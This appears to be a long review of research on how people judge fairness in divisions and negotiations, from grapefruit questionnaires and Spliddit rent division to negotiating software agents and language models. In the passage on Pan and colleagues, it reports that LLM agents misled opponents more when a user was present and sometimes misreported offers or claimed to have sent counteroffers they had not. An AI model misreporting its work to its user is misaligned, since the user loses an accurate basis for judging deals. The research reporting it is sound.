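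In the original survey, Yaari and Bar-Hillel attached their question to the end of a university entrance examination and gave applicants five minutes to answer it. Many probably thought it was part of the test, and someone looking for the correct answer to a problem full of numbers may well solve for the point where two quantities match. This is less worrying because lecture audiences who volunteered their answers responded in much the same way, though an audience at a lecture on justice may also be looking for a correct answer.

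Context can also change people's answers. Faravelli, in *How Context Matters*, asked economics and sociology students about a trade-off between equality and efficiency. The economics students were less likely than the sociology students to favour equality when the question gave minimal information, but the difference disappeared when the same problem had a meaningful context. People who disagree about an abstract division may therefore agree about a real one, and presumably the reverse can also happen.

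Need and taste are hard to tell apart outside a questionnaire. Yaari and Bar-Hillel borrow an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. The sculptor may need them, may have an expensive taste, or may be more productive with them. In the questionnaire, doctors had examined Jones and Smith, and everyone accepted the diagnosis. In an ordinary negotiation, each side would have a motive to describe its tastes as needs.

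### Dividing the rent without envy

Unlike the imaginary Jones and Smith, the housemates who used the website Spliddit were dividing real rent. The non-profit site ran from 2014 to 2022, according to *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024), and applied methods from economics and computer science to everyday problems such as sharing out chores, goods and rooms. To divide an apartment, each housemate privately stated how much they valued each room, and these values had to add up to the total rent. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) describes each person's values as, in effect, a set of proposed prices.

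Spliddit's method for dividing rent produced envy-free divisions, in which nobody would rather have another person's share. Each housemate's gain, which is the value they place on their room minus its price, is at least as large as the gain they would get from any other room.

Suppose Ana and Ben rent a two-room apartment for $1,000. Ana values the large room at $700 and the small one at $300, and Ben values them at $600 and $400. Ana should have the large room, because that maximizes the total value. If she pays $700 for it, she gains nothing and Ben gains $100, because he pays $300 for a room he values at $400. Ana still doesn't envy him, because the small room is worth $300 to her, which is what he pays. If she pays $600, she gains $100 and Ben gains nothing, and he doesn't envy her either. Any price from $600 to $700 for the large room is envy-free.

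Freedom from envy therefore doesn't determine who benefits from the arrangement. Gal, Mash and colleagues, in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (2016), give a more extreme example in which three people rent three rooms for a total of $3. Each person values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. If one person pays the whole rent and the others live for free, nobody envies anyone, because the person who pays has no use for the free rooms.

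Gal and colleagues proposed choosing, from all the envy-free divisions, the one in which the worst-off housemate gains the most. In the three-room example, everyone pays $1. In Ana and Ben's case, Ana pays $650 for the large room, and each of them gains $50. Gal and colleagues proved that this maximin division also makes the gap between the best-off and worst-off housemates the smallest possible in any envy-free division. Helping the worst-off person and reducing inequality therefore never conflict when choosing among envy-free divisions, although they led to different deals in some of Roth and Malouf's lottery games.

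#### What Spliddit's users thought

Spliddit adopted the maximin method in April 2015. Gal and colleagues (2017) then invited 344 people who had divided rent on the site to judge the method, and 46 took part for $10 each. Each participant saw two envy-free divisions of their own apartment, one chosen by the maximin method and the other arbitrary. Every housemate had the same room in both, and only the prices could differ. The researchers changed the other housemates' names and altered their room values by up to 15 percent to protect their privacy. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how happy they were with their own room at its price, and how fair the division was for the others.

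Participants rated the maximin division significantly higher on both questions, whether they had one, two or three housemates. One participant, whom the researchers call Hugo, gained $21 a month under the arbitrary division, while his housemates gained $186 and $825. "It looks like I am overpaying," he wrote. Under the maximin prices, Hugo's rent would have fallen from $2,382 to $2,059, and all three would have gained $344.

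This is good evidence that freedom from envy is not enough for people to call a division fair. Hugo did not want to swap rooms at those prices, but he still objected. The higher ratings for people's own rooms are harder to explain. The rooms and the total rent stayed the same, so each household's total gain was the same under both divisions, and the maximin rule could only move money between housemates. The people who replied may have been the ones who stood to gain. Or the smaller gap may have pleased them, even though they were asked to consider only their own benefit. Gal and colleagues think the gap mattered most, and many of the written comments mentioned it.

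The users saw a chart of everyone's values and prices, so the gap was as visible to them as it was to the students in Istanbul who could see both scores. They had also chosen to use the site and agreed to answer questions about it. The study didn't offer an equal split of the rent as an alternative, so it can't show whether users preferred similar utility to equal money.

If Ben valued both rooms at $500, the maximin price of Ana's room would be $600, and she would pay $200 more than Ben only because she likes the large room better than he does. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that a housemate could find this unfair. Equalising the gains charges people for strong preferences, and someone who thinks preferences should not affect what a person owes would prefer prices based on room size.

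#### Envy and need

Envy-freeness compares people's shares, while a related condition, proportionality, requires each of n people to get at least 1/n of the total value by their own reckoning. When values are additive and two people share everything, the two conditions are equivalent. Most of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents broke both of these modest-seeming conditions. When Smith absorbed 20 milligrams per fruit, the popular division gave Jones 4 grapefruit and Smith 8. Jones would much rather have had Smith's share, and his 400 milligrams were only a third of what all the fruit would have given him. To the onlookers, then, compensating for one person's need can justify giving the other less than the usual minimum and leaving them envious.

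Laboratory evidence on envy-freeness is mixed. Gal and colleagues report in their review that Herreiner and Puppe's participants cared about envy, but less than they cared about efficiency or keeping inequalities small. Schneider and Krämer found that people preferred envy-free divisions to a method in which one person divides and the other chooses. But in an experiment by Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin, people rated divisions from fair-division algorithms as less desirable than imperfect ones that followed no fairness criterion.

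### When users find the mathematics unfair

Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, found that many users questioned the fairness of divisions made by Spliddit, whose website advertised "indisputable fairness guarantees". In a laboratory, 55 people in 20 groups, most of them strangers, used Spliddit to divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for a game. On average, they rated the fairness of both their own result and the group's at about 5 on a seven-point scale. But 30 percent rated their own result at 4 or lower, and 36 percent rated the group's result that low.

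The software took account of participants' differing tastes, but in interviews about two thirds of participants still said that an even distribution was essential to fairness, measured, for example, by the number of tasks or the price of the goods. Many held to this even when everyone had got what they wanted. One person who had come out ahead said, "it's nice that I got more I guess, but it's also not fair." About a third judged their own result by how well it matched the preferences they had entered, and a few thought that a good match could make up for an uneven split.

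Others objected to the way the software measured preferences. To divide goods, every user had to distribute 1,000 points among them, a form of normalisation. Some participants said they had no strong preferences, or would have given way to someone with a good reason, but the fixed total gave their wishes the same weight as everyone else's. For chores, users compared each task with one the software picked at random, and stated how many times they would do one to avoid doing the other once. A person who typed 10 where another would have typed 2 could skew the whole division. Some participants also entered false values to get what they wanted or to help someone else. Gal and colleagues doubt that false values matter much when dividing rent, because most users don't know how the method works. Lee and Baykal's participants still tried them, often without getting the result they hoped for.

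So some of the complaints were about the inputs. If the numbers users type don't match their actual preferences, a division that is envy-free by those numbers may still leave someone envious. A user who calls that division unfair may not object to envy-freeness as a principle.

#### Talking it over

Lee and Baykal then compared the software with discussion. They had 103 people, in 33 groups, divide chores such as washing dishes, mopping and making lemonade, and then do them in a laboratory kitchen. About half the groups used Spliddit, and the others had ten minutes to talk. People rated their own chores as fairer after a discussion (6.0 on the seven-point scale) than after using Spliddit (4.8). They also rated the group's division as fairer, and their opinions did not change once they had done the work.

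The groups that talked chose their own standards. In some, people volunteered for tasks and the rest shared what was left. One group sorted the chores into long and short ones and gave each person one of each, an equal split by time. Many gave tasks to whoever was quickest at them. Fourteen people said they had compromised for the sake of the others, which the software could not record.

Discussion may have led to better divisions, or people may have been more forgiving of divisions they had made themselves. Lee and Baykal compared the ratings but not the divisions, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The interviews suggest that participation mattered. One person called a bad task fair because they had volunteered for it. Fourteen people assumed that the others were content because they had accepted their chores. That inference is risky, since responders in ultimatum games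 often accept offers they resent.

Ratings also varied with personality. People who described themselves as influential in groups thought their group's division much fairer after a discussion than after using Spliddit, while those who described themselves as less influential saw little difference. The statistical evidence is borderline, but the pattern fits the worry that discussion favors people who are good at it. In the earlier interviews, 14 of the 55 participants valued Spliddit because they could avoid an awkward conversation, and nine thought it fairer than people because it was objective.

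These findings are compatible with those of Gal and colleagues. Hugo and the other users could see everyone's values when they compared two sets of prices from the same kind of software, and they preferred the more equal set. Lee and Baykal's participants could not see the values that others had entered, so they could not check whether an uneven division reflected different tastes and had only the number of chores as evidence of fairness.

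### What each kind of judge can reveal

Yaari and Bar-Hillel think that what people say ought to happen is a better guide to justice than what they do. Gaertner quotes their later view that strategic and political considerations inevitably contaminate behaviour. Impartial respondents are also the only ones of these judges to whom a researcher can describe a need, a taste or a mistaken belief while holding the numbers fixed. The weakness of their judgements is that they have no real consequences, which makes it easy to take 8 grapefruit away from an imaginary man. *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game* (Telle and Tjøtta, 2023) describes a game that partly remedies this. Spectators decide how much to redistribute between two other people who have received unequal amounts, so their decisions have real consequences, though not for themselves.

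People who use division software have their own preferences about what is being divided, which laboratory bargainers usually lack. Herreiner and Puppe wrote that the goods in their own experiments were only "temporary substitutes for money". But a user's rating mixes a judgement of the division with feelings about a high rent, a confusing screen or having no say. Bargainers show how much they will give up for a fair deal, but their choices also reflect power and fear of failing to agree.

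The disagreement between these groups about taste may therefore be smaller than it looks. Most onlookers would not compensate Smith for liking fruit less, and many Spliddit users wanted equal quantities whatever people liked, so both resisted letting tastes alone decide how much someone gets. Bargainers who equalised points or money could not show whether they agreed, because their payoffs did not depend on needs or tastes. Lee and Baykal's discussion groups came closest to combining the three positions, since they negotiated over real chores and then rated the result. If an outsider rated the same divisions without knowing which came from a discussion, the ratings could help show whether talking had made the divisions fairer or had only made them seem fairer to the participants.

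## How people judge fairness when software negotiates

Spliddit calculated a division from numbers its users typed in. Other programs bargain with a person or another program by making offers, turning offers down and reaching agreements. Researchers call such a program an agent because it usually acts for somebody. A person may instruct an agent, negotiate against one, or let one advise both sides.

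When agents are involved, it becomes important to distinguish whether a deal is fair from whether people feel it is fair. A deal is fair by some rule, such as equal gains, and anyone who knows what it is worth to both sides can check it. Whether it feels fair is one person's judgement, usually made knowing only one side's payoff. Ben might call a week in Rome fair only because he can't see Ana's score, and somebody else might resent an equal split because the other side was rude. An agent can affect both. It helps determine what each side gets, and it is often a person's main source of information about what the other side wanted and offered.

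### Instructing an agent

People who instruct an agent decide in advance how it should act, instead of reacting to offers as they arrive. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four online experiments that test whether this changes how fairly people behave. Earlier results were mixed, and in one study people demanded more through an agent than in person.

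In the first experiment, 197 people each received 20 lottery tickets for a $30 prize and offered some of them to another participant. Some made the offer directly, while others entered it as an instruction to an agent that could not change it. Everyone played the ultimatum game and an impunity game, in which a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer keeps their share. Over both games, people offered an average of 7.2 tickets through an agent and 6.4 directly, so offers through agents were closer to an equal split, though still well short of it.

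Responders became stricter when they used an agent. When offered only 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets, they accepted 62 percent of the time in direct play, but 39 percent of the time if they had told an agent beforehand which offers to accept. A further experiment with 300 people traced the difference to deciding in advance. Participants who filled in the same list of acceptable offers without an agent accepted 46 percent of the unfair offers, compared with 45 percent through an agent and 60 percent in direct play. Someone who has to decide about every possible offer sees an offer of 2 tickets next to an offer of 10, and may find it harder to justify accepting 2.

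In the last experiment, 96 people sold mobile phones to a buyer whose offers never gave them more than about a fifth of the 760 points they could earn. Of those who used an agent, 23 percent reached an agreement, compared with 44 percent of those who negotiated directly. The agent users also made higher final demands, at 484 points against 307. De Melo and colleagues take this as more evidence that instructing an agent increases people's concern for fairness. But the sellers did not know the buyer's scores, and a seller who just wanted more would have behaved the same way. The offers in the first experiment are better evidence, because making a fairer offer there meant giving up tickets.

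People also offered less to another participant's agent (6.3 tickets) than to a participant directly (7.3), although a person would supposedly receive the tickets either way. They accepted unfair offers from agents and from people about equally often, whereas participants in the coin experiment refused a person's offer more often than a computer's. The computer in that experiment chose at random, while these agents passed on a person's decision.

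### Choosing an agent's tactics

People in the ticket games decided only how much to offer or accept, but most negotiators also decide what to reveal and whether to bluff. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) listed 17 tactics and asked people how willing they would be to authorise each one, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). The deceptive tactics included misstating one's goals, hiding one's real limit and making a show of disappointment.

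In their first study, 741 people imagined an important negotiation, such as buying a house. Those who expected to instruct an agent rated the deceptive tactics at 4.2 on average, compared with 3.9 among those who expected to negotiate for themselves. Expecting to use an agent therefore seemed to make people slightly less scrupulous. People with more negotiating experience were more willing to deceive in person, but experience made no clear difference among those who expected to use an agent. Novices were apparently more willing to deceive through an agent than in person. A second study, with 173 people, found a difference between agents and direct negotiation in the same direction, but it was too small to be reliable in a sample of that size.

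A single negotiation could also change people's instructions. In the third study, 190 people set up an agent, spent ten minutes bargaining with what they believed was another participant's agent, and then rated the tactics again. Some faced a fair opponent, and others a tough one that began by demanding nearly everything. Willingness to deceive fell from 4.3 to 4.0 after the fair opponent and rose from 4.1 to 4.3 after the tough one, although the rise was not significant by itself. Whether the opponent was polite or rude made no clear difference. None of the opponents lied or withheld information, so people were not just copying deception they had experienced. *Welcome to the Real World*, a 2018 paper by Mell, Lucas and Gratch, appears to describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

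These results may not contradict the ticket experiments, because people can want an even division and still think it acceptable to hide their limit. In all three studies, Mell and colleagues found that people were far more willing to withhold information (about 5.1 out of 7) than to misrepresent facts (about 3.7). Participants in the ticket games had no information to hide. The stakes also differed, since participants in the first two tactics studies only imagined negotiating.

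Misrepresentation can affect judgements of fairness because negotiators can judge a deal only by the preferences they have been told about. If those preferences are false, a deal can seem to give both sides similar utility when their true payoffs are far apart. Mell and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Gratch and others as evidence that misrepresentation is effective in negotiation. An agent that gained this way could still get good ratings for fairness, which would show only that people had believed it.

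### Bargaining against an agent

Even without deception, what people get from an agent poorly predicts how they feel about the negotiation. In *Subjective Perceptions in Wartime Negotiation* (2013), Wang, Pynadath and Marsella had 240 people play four games against a computer agent over a disputed territory. The two sides exchanged offers and could also lose troops in battles. A complete military victory gave the winner the whole territory. After each game, people rated their feelings about the outcome, the process, themselves and their relationship with the opponent.

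People who got more territory were more satisfied, but the correlations were only 0.35 for the outcome, 0.34 for the process, 0.25 for the relationship and 0.11 for feelings about themselves. Territory therefore accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in satisfaction with the outcome and about 1 percent of the variation in feelings about themselves. How far people ended up from their opening demand predicted satisfaction somewhat better.

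People who won everything were about as satisfied with the outcome as those who got a smaller-than-average share. They were less satisfied than those who got a larger-than-average share, who had nearly always got it by agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an agreement, though a player who had won by force may also have regretted losing troops. When the two sides did agree, people were less satisfied the longer it had taken.

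#### Selfish and fair agents

Ten years later, agents could bargain in ordinary sentences. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained six of them to divide books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each side. About 100 people negotiated with each agent. Each side could earn up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

Three of the agents were "selfish", meaning that they were trained with a reward for only the points they won. The other three were "fair", and their reward was their own points minus three quarters of the gap between the two sides' points. This is the Fehr-Schmidt formula with α and β both set at 0.75. A deal that gives a fair agent 8 points and the other side 5 earns it a reward of 5.75, less than the 6 it would earn from a deal of 6 points each. The agents also had different training partners.

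| Agent's goal | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Program imitating people | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5% |
| Selfish | Program imitating people | 4.7 | 5.6 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.6 | 5.2 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.2 | 5.9 | 10% |

The program that imitated people gave in easily because it had learned from conversations that mostly ended in agreement. A selfish agent that trained with this program never learned to compromise, and real people walked away from a fifth of their negotiations with that agent. Another selfish agent, which trained against a stubborn partner, learned to make concessions because it got nothing whenever neither gave way.

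Overall, people were more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them better. But the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner came close to the fair agents on both ratings. People also earned at least as many points with it as with the fair agents, and the average payoff gap was about as small. An agent can evidently produce fairly equal results without aiming for equality, at least when the other side can walk away. Chawla and colleagues asked about satisfaction and liking, not fairness, and their agents were small neural networks much less capable than current language models.

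#### The path to the same offer

How an agent reaches its final offer can affect how fair people think the agent is. Mania, Miedema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Voice on Human-Agent Negotiation*, had 121 people negotiate the price, warranty and service agreement of a phone with an automated salesman. One version of the salesman made steady concessions, and another barely moved until the last two rounds. Both would eventually offer the buyer 285 of a possible 570 points. People rated the steady version 4.25 out of 7 for negotiating fairly and reasonably, and the other version 3.65. This fits Albin's distinction between a fair process and a fair outcome.

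The salesman spoke through recordings by an actor, who used either a dominant voice (low, loud and clipped) or a gentle one. The voice had no overall effect on perceived fairness. The dominant voice lowered fairness ratings among the 68 people who described themselves as collaborative negotiators, but not among the 53 who described themselves as competitive. This finding is weak because Mania and colleagues made 28 comparisons within these two groups and found two significant differences, when chance alone would produce one or two. The voice also did not affect answers to a question about whether the salesman had sought an unfair advantage.

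### Language models as bargainers

Large language models can negotiate without special training, but they don't necessarily bargain as people do. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They played in groups of three, each player starting with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while the other colours had private values between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing swaps, and the people received their gains in cash.

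People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. Like Roth and Malouf's players who could not compare cash values, they seem to have fallen back on counting. But trading equal numbers of chips doesn't guarantee equal gains. Suppose a blue chip is worth 45 cents to one player and 95 cents to another, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the first player trades a blue chip for a green one, the first gains 5 cents and the second gains 45, and neither can see the difference. Qian and colleagues think people were following a norm of fairness, and some players wrote that they had tried to be fair. One-for-one swaps may also have appealed to people because they are easy to work out.

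The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent of the greatest possible total gain and groups of people achieved 59 percent, even though their negotiating styles differed. Agents designed specifically for this game gained the most, by making demanding proposals that other players frequently rejected. Each kind of player played only with its own kind, and nobody rated the fairness of a trade, so the experiment can't show how people would feel about an agent that gives too much away, or how soon they would take advantage of it.

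Newer models don't always concede so readily. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with eight recent models and seven negotiation games. In some runs, an agent had only written instructions, while in others it could consult a user, played by another language model. Agents with a user bargained harder and got payoffs 13.7 percent higher on average.

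They also misled the other side about twice as often, for example by misstating what it had offered. In 14.3 percent of games they misled or wrongly pressured their own user. Some agents reported an offer incorrectly or claimed to have sent a counteroffer when they hadn't. This behaviour was unrelated to how much they earned. The user could not see the conversation between the agents, so a real person in that position would have to judge the fairness of a deal from the agent's report, and could approve or resent an offer that the other side had never made. Pan and colleagues had no human participants, so how often people would notice such errors is unknown.

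### Do people notice that a weaker agent got them less?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) looked at what people think of deals made for them by agents of different quality. In December 2025, the company set up a marketplace for 69 of its employees. Its language model, Claude, interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what price. Their agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals without consulting them again.

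The company ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants did not know about the difference. One of the Opus-only runs was real, and after its 186 deals people brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

Opus agents got better prices than agents using Haiku, the weaker model. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more on average when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, which is substantial in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, a broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of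 the people who gave them. The choice of model may therefore matter more than the tactics people choose for their agent.

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, both almost exactly in the middle. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

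Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The evidence suggests this, especially since participants saw their results from all four markets before answering and could have compared prices. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer their results with Opus for the difference to be statistically significant.

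The fairness scale also makes the averages hard to interpret. An average of 4 could mean that everyone thought the deals fair, or that equal numbers thought them unfair in opposite directions. If the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, a weak agent's bad purchases and bad sales would tend to cancel out in the average.

A worse price is not necessarily unfair. Suppose the bicycle's seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. Under the equal-gains rule, the fair price is $55. At $38 the seller gains $8 and the buyer $42, while at $65 the seller gains $35 and the buyer $15. The gains are closer to equal at $65, the stronger agent's price, but they still differ, and an even stronger agent might push the price further from $55. The people who rated the deals could not have compared the gains, because each knew only their own limit.

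### Fairer ratings at the same price

In Project Deal, prices changed and fairness ratings did not. The reverse happened in Yang and Nyarko's trial, where a language model proposed revised deals after confidential interviews. People who had this help rated their final agreement's fairness to both sides at 5.55 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.84 for people who did not, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The model kept the original price in 73 of 75 cases, so price changes can't explain much of the improvement.

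The language model's proposals left the price unchanged, but all included other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 16 percent of the original agreements in those pairs had any such terms. The new terms did not necessarily narrow the payoff gap, because a quick transfer might be worth far more to the buyer than to the seller. But people who had this help believed more strongly that the other side was satisfied (5.99 against 5.64), which would give them less reason to think the deal one-sided.

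Part of the difference may come from the attention people received in the interview, since the other pairs had no comparable conversation. If attention had made people rate more generously, they should also have rated the agreement as clearer, and they did not. But both groups rated clarity above 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

Older software for improving finished agreements was much less successful. It calculated better deals from preferences that people had stated as numbers before they negotiated. Yang and Nyarko describe a study of one such system, Inspire, in which 163 pairs had reached an inefficient agreement. Only 52 of those pairs entered the phase for improving it, and 21 got a better deal. Users of an earlier system found that their preferences had changed during the talks, and they disliked having to reopen the bargaining. The language model instead asked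 people what they wanted after the first agreement, and they only had to accept or refuse its proposal.

That final say may matter to people apart from the outcome. Yang and Nyarko also cite a 2026 study by Zhu and others, with more than 200 participants, in which people did better with an AI delegate that negotiated for them but preferred an AI adviser that left them in control. The study was about preference rather than fairness, but its result resembles Lee and Baykal's finding that people thought a division of household chores fairer if they had talked it over themselves.

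## Building a negotiating agent that people will judge fair

A programmer who wants an agent to bargain fairly has to turn fairness into something the agent can calculate. The work has roughly five steps:

1. Estimate how much the other side values each possible deal.
2. Score the candidate deals for both sides.
3. Apply a fairness rule to the scores, such as maximin or the Nash solution.
4. Make an offer, and update the estimate when the other side replies.
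5. Explain the offer to the people who have to accept it.

An agent can score deals and apply a fairness rule with simple arithmetic. Whether people judge the result fair depends more on how well the agent has guessed what they want and how much of its reasoning they can see.

### Estimating what the other side wants

A simple way to estimate an opponent's priorities assumes that people rarely give way on what matters most to them. *Investigation of the fairness metrics in automated negotiations* (Rubio Bizcaino, 2022) describes agents that compare the opponent's last two offers, add 0.1 to the weight of every issue that stayed the same, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose such an agent bargains with Ben over the trip to Rome or Oslo, starting with weights of 0.5 each for city and length. If Ben switches cities but still asks for three days, the weight on length rises to 0.55.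 Its true weight is about 0.71, because length changes Ben's score by 50 points and the city changes it by 20. Six such comparisons would bring the estimate close to the true weight, and more would push it too high.

Trestioreanu (2022), in *Integrating fairness in opponent modeling*, examines a more elaborate method. The agent starts with several hypotheses, for example that Ben likes short trips, long trips or trips of a particular length, and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that fit each new offer. It judges the fit by assuming that opponents open with their favourite deal and concede gradually. If someone opens with a reasonable compromise instead, the agent may mistake it for what they want most.

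An agent can also ask the other side what it wants. The agent in *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) asks early in the negotiation and, if the answer is unclear, assumes that the other side's preferences are the opposite of its own. That assumption can lead to a bad deal for the other side. Ana scores a book at 20 and a lamp at 5, so an agent bargaining for her would assume that Ben scores a book at 5 and a lamp at 20. It would offer him all the lamps and believe that both sides get 80 points, the best possible deal by any of the usual rules. Ben would actually get 40, less than he would from half of the books and half of the lamps.

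Some agents also observe the person they are negotiating with. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes one that responds to emotion and keeps adjusting how it reads a particular person. An agent may be able to tell from a frown that an offer is unwelcome, but not whether the person dislikes the payoff gap or just wants more.

### Comparing the usual measures

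Once an agent has scores for both sides, it can rate a deal by the gap between the scores, the lower score, the total, or the deal's distance from a recommended solution on a graph of the two scores. The table gives these measures for the books and lamps. Its recommended solutions are the ones that allow lotteries, which give Ana 66.7 and Ben 50 under the Nash rule and 57.1 each under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The second number in each cell applies when Ben's scores are halved.

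| Deal | Distance to Nash | Distance to Kalai-Smorodinsky | Payoff gap | Lowest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything to each | 16.7 / 16.7 | 10.1 / 8.0 | 0 / 25 | 50 / 25 | 100 / 75 |
| Two books to Ana, the rest to Ben | 33.3 / 28.5 | 21.4 / 18.3 | 30 / 5 | 40 / 35 | 110 / 75 |
| Three books to Ana, the rest to Ben | 8.3 / 7.1 | 3.6 / 3.1 | 5 / 32.5 | 55 / 27.5 | 115 / 87.5 |
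| All books to Ana, all lamps to Ben | 16.7 / 14.2 | 28.6 / 24.4 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 20 | 120 / 100 |

With the original scores, giving Ana three books ranks best by both distances and by the lowest score. Splitting everything in half ranks best by the payoff gap, even though Ana and Ben would both score more if she got three books. Giving her all the books produces the highest total.

If Ben's scores are halved, the best deal by payoff gap or by lowest score becomes the one that gives Ana only two books. The other measures keep their first choice, but the distances can still rank other deals differently. Splitting everything in half and giving Ana all the books were equally far from the Nash solution, and now giving her all the books is closer. This happens because halving Ben's scores makes his losses count for less in the distance, even though the Nash solution itself is scale-invariant.

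Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) warn in *The current state of automated negotiation theory* that the total score can hide unfair outcomes when the two sides' scales differ greatly. They suggest using the square root of the product of the scores, which is less sensitive to differences in scale. Like the Nash solution, it ranks the deals in the same order after Ben's scores are halved. Normalising the scores first would restore every original number in the table, but the agent would ignore the possibility that Ben really has half as much at stake.

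### What simulations can show

Rubio Bizcaino tested whether such measures distinguish fair agents from selfish ones. Seven agents played 20 tournaments on a problem with ten million possible deals. Two used strategies meant to be fair, such as matching the opponent's concessions. Four considered only their own scores, and the last made random offers, most of which gave it more than 60 percent of its maximum.

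On average, the fair agents' deals were 21 percent closer to the Nash solution than the other agents' deals. Much of this difference came from one agent that conceded almost nothing until the deadline. Without it, the difference is about 9 percent. The random agent came closer to the Nash solution than one of the fair agents did, although it had no information about its opponents' preferences. The totals were almost the same for every agent.

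Rubio Bizcaino recommends combining measures, for example by also counting the rounds an agent takes to agree. In the simulation, the random agent took 29 rounds on average, and the agent that matched concessions took 187. But slow bargaining is an odd sign of fairness, and people tend to be less satisfied when an agreement takes longer. The simulation also relied on the assumption that the fair agents were fair, and no person judged any of the deals, so the results show only how well the measures match their designer's opinion.

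### BOFA and adjustable fairness rules

Most agents have one fairness rule built in. Blagoev (2022), in *BOFA*, proposed a framework in which the user can change it. A BOFA agent values a deal by the formula

V = c₁ · utility + c₂ · Fₛ + c₃ · F_d

Here utility is the agent's own score, and the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each part counts. Static fairness, Fₛ, compares the deal with a target chosen in advance, such as equal scores or the Nash solution. It is 0 when the deal meets the target and falls towards −1 as the deal moves away from it in either direction. Blagoev reasons that giving people more than their fair share is kinder but not fairer. Dynamic fairness, F_d, moves the target in the opponent's favour if the opponent makes better progress towards a fair deal than expected, and against the opponent otherwise.

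If the target is equal scores, the agent measures the angle between a deal and the diagonal line on which both scores are the same. A deal that gives Ana three books is 2.5 degrees off the line, and one that gives her all the books is 18 degrees off. The penalty for the angle rises slowly at first, so the agent doesn't reject a good deal over a trivial gap between the scores.

Blagoev ran two BOFA agents against three others on a problem with 576 possible deals. The agent that aimed for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ended an average of 0.034 away from it, on a scale where each side's best score is 1. A purely selfish agent ended 0.043 away. The difference is small, perhaps because both sides could get about 80 percent of their maximum on this problem, so their interests conflicted little. The BOFA agents also scored slightly higher than the others.

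If users can choose their agent's fairness rule, agents with conflicting rules may fail to agree. When two agents each aimed to get twice as much as the other, all 20 negotiations ended without agreement. When one agent aimed for twice as much and the other for equality, 18 of 20 failed. Even when each agent aimed to give the other side twice as much, four negotiations failed. An agent with an adjustable rule therefore also needs a way to compromise between rules.

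*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) describes a hypothetical design that leaves more of that work to the user. A person who wants to negotiate fairly chooses between equality, need and reward in proportion to contribution. The agent then plots the possible deals and marks those that fit the choice. In the paper's example, the user wants to give a poorer opponent the larger share, but the opponent, whose pride is hurt, insists on equality. The user solves this by adding a small job for the opponent to the deal, so that the larger share is also an equal exchange. An agent limited to a fixed list of issues could not have found that solution.

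### Designs tried with people

*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) was an early attempt to combine a fairness rule with language models. Its agent was selling a used car for at least $12,500 to a buyer who could pay at most $13,500, so equal gains required a price of $13,000. At each turn, the agent guessed how much there was to divide and calculated the maximin price. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, suggested five possible moves, and a second program searched ahead for the one most likely to lead to that price.

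Thirty people each bargained as buyers with this fairness-driven agent and with GPT-4. The average gap between the buyer's and seller's gains was about $300 with the fairness-driven agent and $610 with GPT-4. But the buyers paid an average of $330 more to the fairness-driven agent ($13,032, compared with $12,702 to GPT-4). They rated the two agents almost the same for negotiating skill and for seeming human. Shea and Yu did not ask them whether the price was fair, and the buyers did not know the seller's limit.

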